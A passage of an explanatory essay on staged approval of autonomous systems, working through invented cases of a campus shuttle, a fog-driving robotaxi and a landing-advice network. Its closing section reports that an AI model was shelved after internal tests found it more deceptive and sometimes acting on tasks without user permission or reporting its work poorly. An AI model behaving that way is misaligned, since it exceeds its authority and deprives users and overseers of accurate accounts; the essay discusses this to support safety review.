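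A regulator can reduce this danger by stating in every deferral what evidence is missing, when the next review will take place and which uses remain allowed. "More testing needed" is too vague. For example, the regulator could bar a company from operating after dark until its cars have detected a dummy pedestrian in 600 consecutive night trials, commit to reviewing the results on 1 March, and allow daytime service to continue.

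The company then knows what to work on. Continued daytime service keeps some of the benefit and produces more data. Fixing the pass mark in advance also prevents either party from moving it after seeing the results. The retinal screening trial fixed its 85% sensitivity target this way.

A review date doesn't guarantee a decision, because a cautious regulator can keep postponing it. One remedy is to require written reasons for each extension and let the company appeal. If the evidence meets the pass mark, the regulator should have to approve the use or identify a new hazard. If the promised verification method still doesn't work, the regulator should consider other evidence or refuse openly. The company shouldn't gain permission just because the date has passed, since it could then simply wait.

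### Three invented cases

The criteria lead to different decisions for these three systems. The details and numbers are invented, except where they come from earlier examples.

| Question | Shuttle on a fixed route | Robotaxi on motorways in fog | Landing network that advises a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a severe hazard that no ready method addresses? | No: staged encounters cover the route well | Yes: a stopped vehicle hidden by fog | Only in low visibility |
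| Is there a dependable fallback? | Yes: a laser scanner and the brakes | No: stopping in lane is dangerous | Yes: the crew and their instruments |
| Can the operator limit exposure? | Yes: two vehicles on one loop | Partly: fog can form during a trip | Yes: by airport and weather |
| Is the harm irreversible or fleet-wide? | Possibly, but a death is unlikely at this speed | Yes: both are possible | Yes, if the crew follows bad advice |
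| Would operation reveal failures in time? | Yes: an attendant logs every emergency stop | No: the cars drive too little in fog | Partly: flight recordings show missed warnings |
| Is the missing evidence obtainable within a stated period? | Yes: within weeks | Yes for light fog, not for dense fog | Yes for good visibility |

#### The shuttle

The campus shuttle drives in daylight at up to 20 km/h and failed to detect 10 of 10,000 staged pedestrians. Suppose it also has a laser scanner that applies the brakes whenever anything is within 8 metres of its path. The scanner uses no learned component, and the shuttle can stop within 7 metres.

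Two shuttles might meet 4,000 pedestrians in their path each year. At the measured rate, the network would miss about four of them. If the scanner misses 1 person in 1,000 and its misses are independent of the network's, both would miss the same person once in 250 years. But if the scanner misses 1 in 10 of the people whom the network misses, both would miss the same person once every two and a half years. This could happen if, for example, both have trouble detecting someone lying on the ground.

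Engineers should therefore use dummies to stage 300 variations of the encounters that the network missed, which would take three weeks at 20 trials a day. If the scanner stops the shuttle every time, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the people the network misses, and the expected time between misses by both systems rises to at least 25 years.

The shuttle should enter service in stages. After the scanner tests, it can carry passengers for three months with an attendant who can stop it. It can then run without the attendant if the log contains no scanner failures, and the regulator should review the service six months after that. The shuttle should not run at dusk until the engineers have repeated the scanner tests in that light.

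#### The robotaxi

Suppose a company already runs robotaxis in a city and wants to use motorways in all weather, including fog. At 110 km/h, a car with the shuttle's reaction time and brakes needs 132 metres to stop. If it can detect obstacles only 50 metres ahead, it has to slow to about 65 km/h, and a lorry behind it may be going much faster. Radar works in fog, but it is often hard to distinguish a stopped car from a bridge or a road sign by radar.

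Road testing would take too long to settle the matter. If 500 cars each drive 150 motorway miles a day and 1% of those miles are foggy, the fleet covers 750 foggy miles a day. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in such fog. To show that its cars are no worse, the company would need 1.5 million foggy miles without an injury crash, which would take the fleet five and a half years.

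The company should defer driverless motorway trips in fog. Some test centres can produce artificial fog, where the company can measure how far away its cars detect a stopped vehicle. It should run 300 trials in each of four ranges of visibility, and another 300 in which a sensor fails and the car has to reach the hard shoulder. At 20 trials a day, these 1,500 trials take 75 days. Meanwhile, people can drive the cars on motorways to record real fog.

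Motorway trips in clear weather may start sooner, but only after the company has tested how the car handles sudden fog. A ban on starting trips in fog doesn't help a car that is already on the motorway when visibility drops. In three months, the company should be able to show on a track that the car slows gradually and takes the next exit, and to arrange for weather warnings to cancel trips.

The regulator should review the fog results after 12 months. If they are good, it could allow a small number of cars to drive in light fog, with visibility above 200 metres, from month 18. The regulator should refuse use in dense fog, because nobody can yet name both a convincing test and a date for it, and should invite a new application when someone can.

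#### The landing network

This network examines camera images during an airliner's approach and advises the pilot to continue or to go around (break off the landing and climb away). Its most dangerous error is advising the pilot to continue a bad approach. In good visibility, the crew can see the runway and compare the advice with their instruments.

The network should run in the background first, then give advice in good visibility, with its use in low visibility deferred. A hundred airliners that each land four times a day make 146,000 landings a year. If 3% of the approaches, or about 4,400, call for a go-around and the network catches all of them in the background, its miss rate is probably below 1 in 1,400. The recordings would also reveal false alarms, and a needless go-around has risks of its own. At one false alarm per 1,000 good approaches, the fleet would have about 140 a year.

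A year of flights may not include an approach to the wrong runway, so engineers have to stage such approaches in a simulator and with a test aircraft. Running the network in the background also can't show how pilots respond to bad advice. To test this, the company could give 100 crews one wrong "continue" each in a simulator, without warning them. If every crew rejects it, the true share of crews who would follow such advice is probably below 3%. Pilots who have used a reliable network for years may trust it more, so the company should repeat this trial after the network enters service.

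Both studies could finish within 12 months, and the network could begin advising crews in good visibility at month 18 if the aviation regulator accepts the results. In Europe, EASA's Level C limit would exclude the network if the hazard assessors decide that wrong advice could cause a hazardous or catastrophic failure despite the crew's checks. Low-visibility use should have its own review at month 36, because the crew can't check the advice by looking outside and may have only seconds to question it.

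### General-purpose AI agents

Developers of general-purpose AI agents, which carry out computer tasks for people, have begun to make similar decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead with tasks without the user's permission, according to Reuters (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work, according to a later Reuters report (The Standard, *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*). On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, ideally as rigorous as a safety case, before any frontier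 reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases as a long-term aim and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover this type of training but not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. This resembles staged deployment and lets OpenAI stop a model before customers depend on it, but an agent with access to outside systems can still do harm during internal use.
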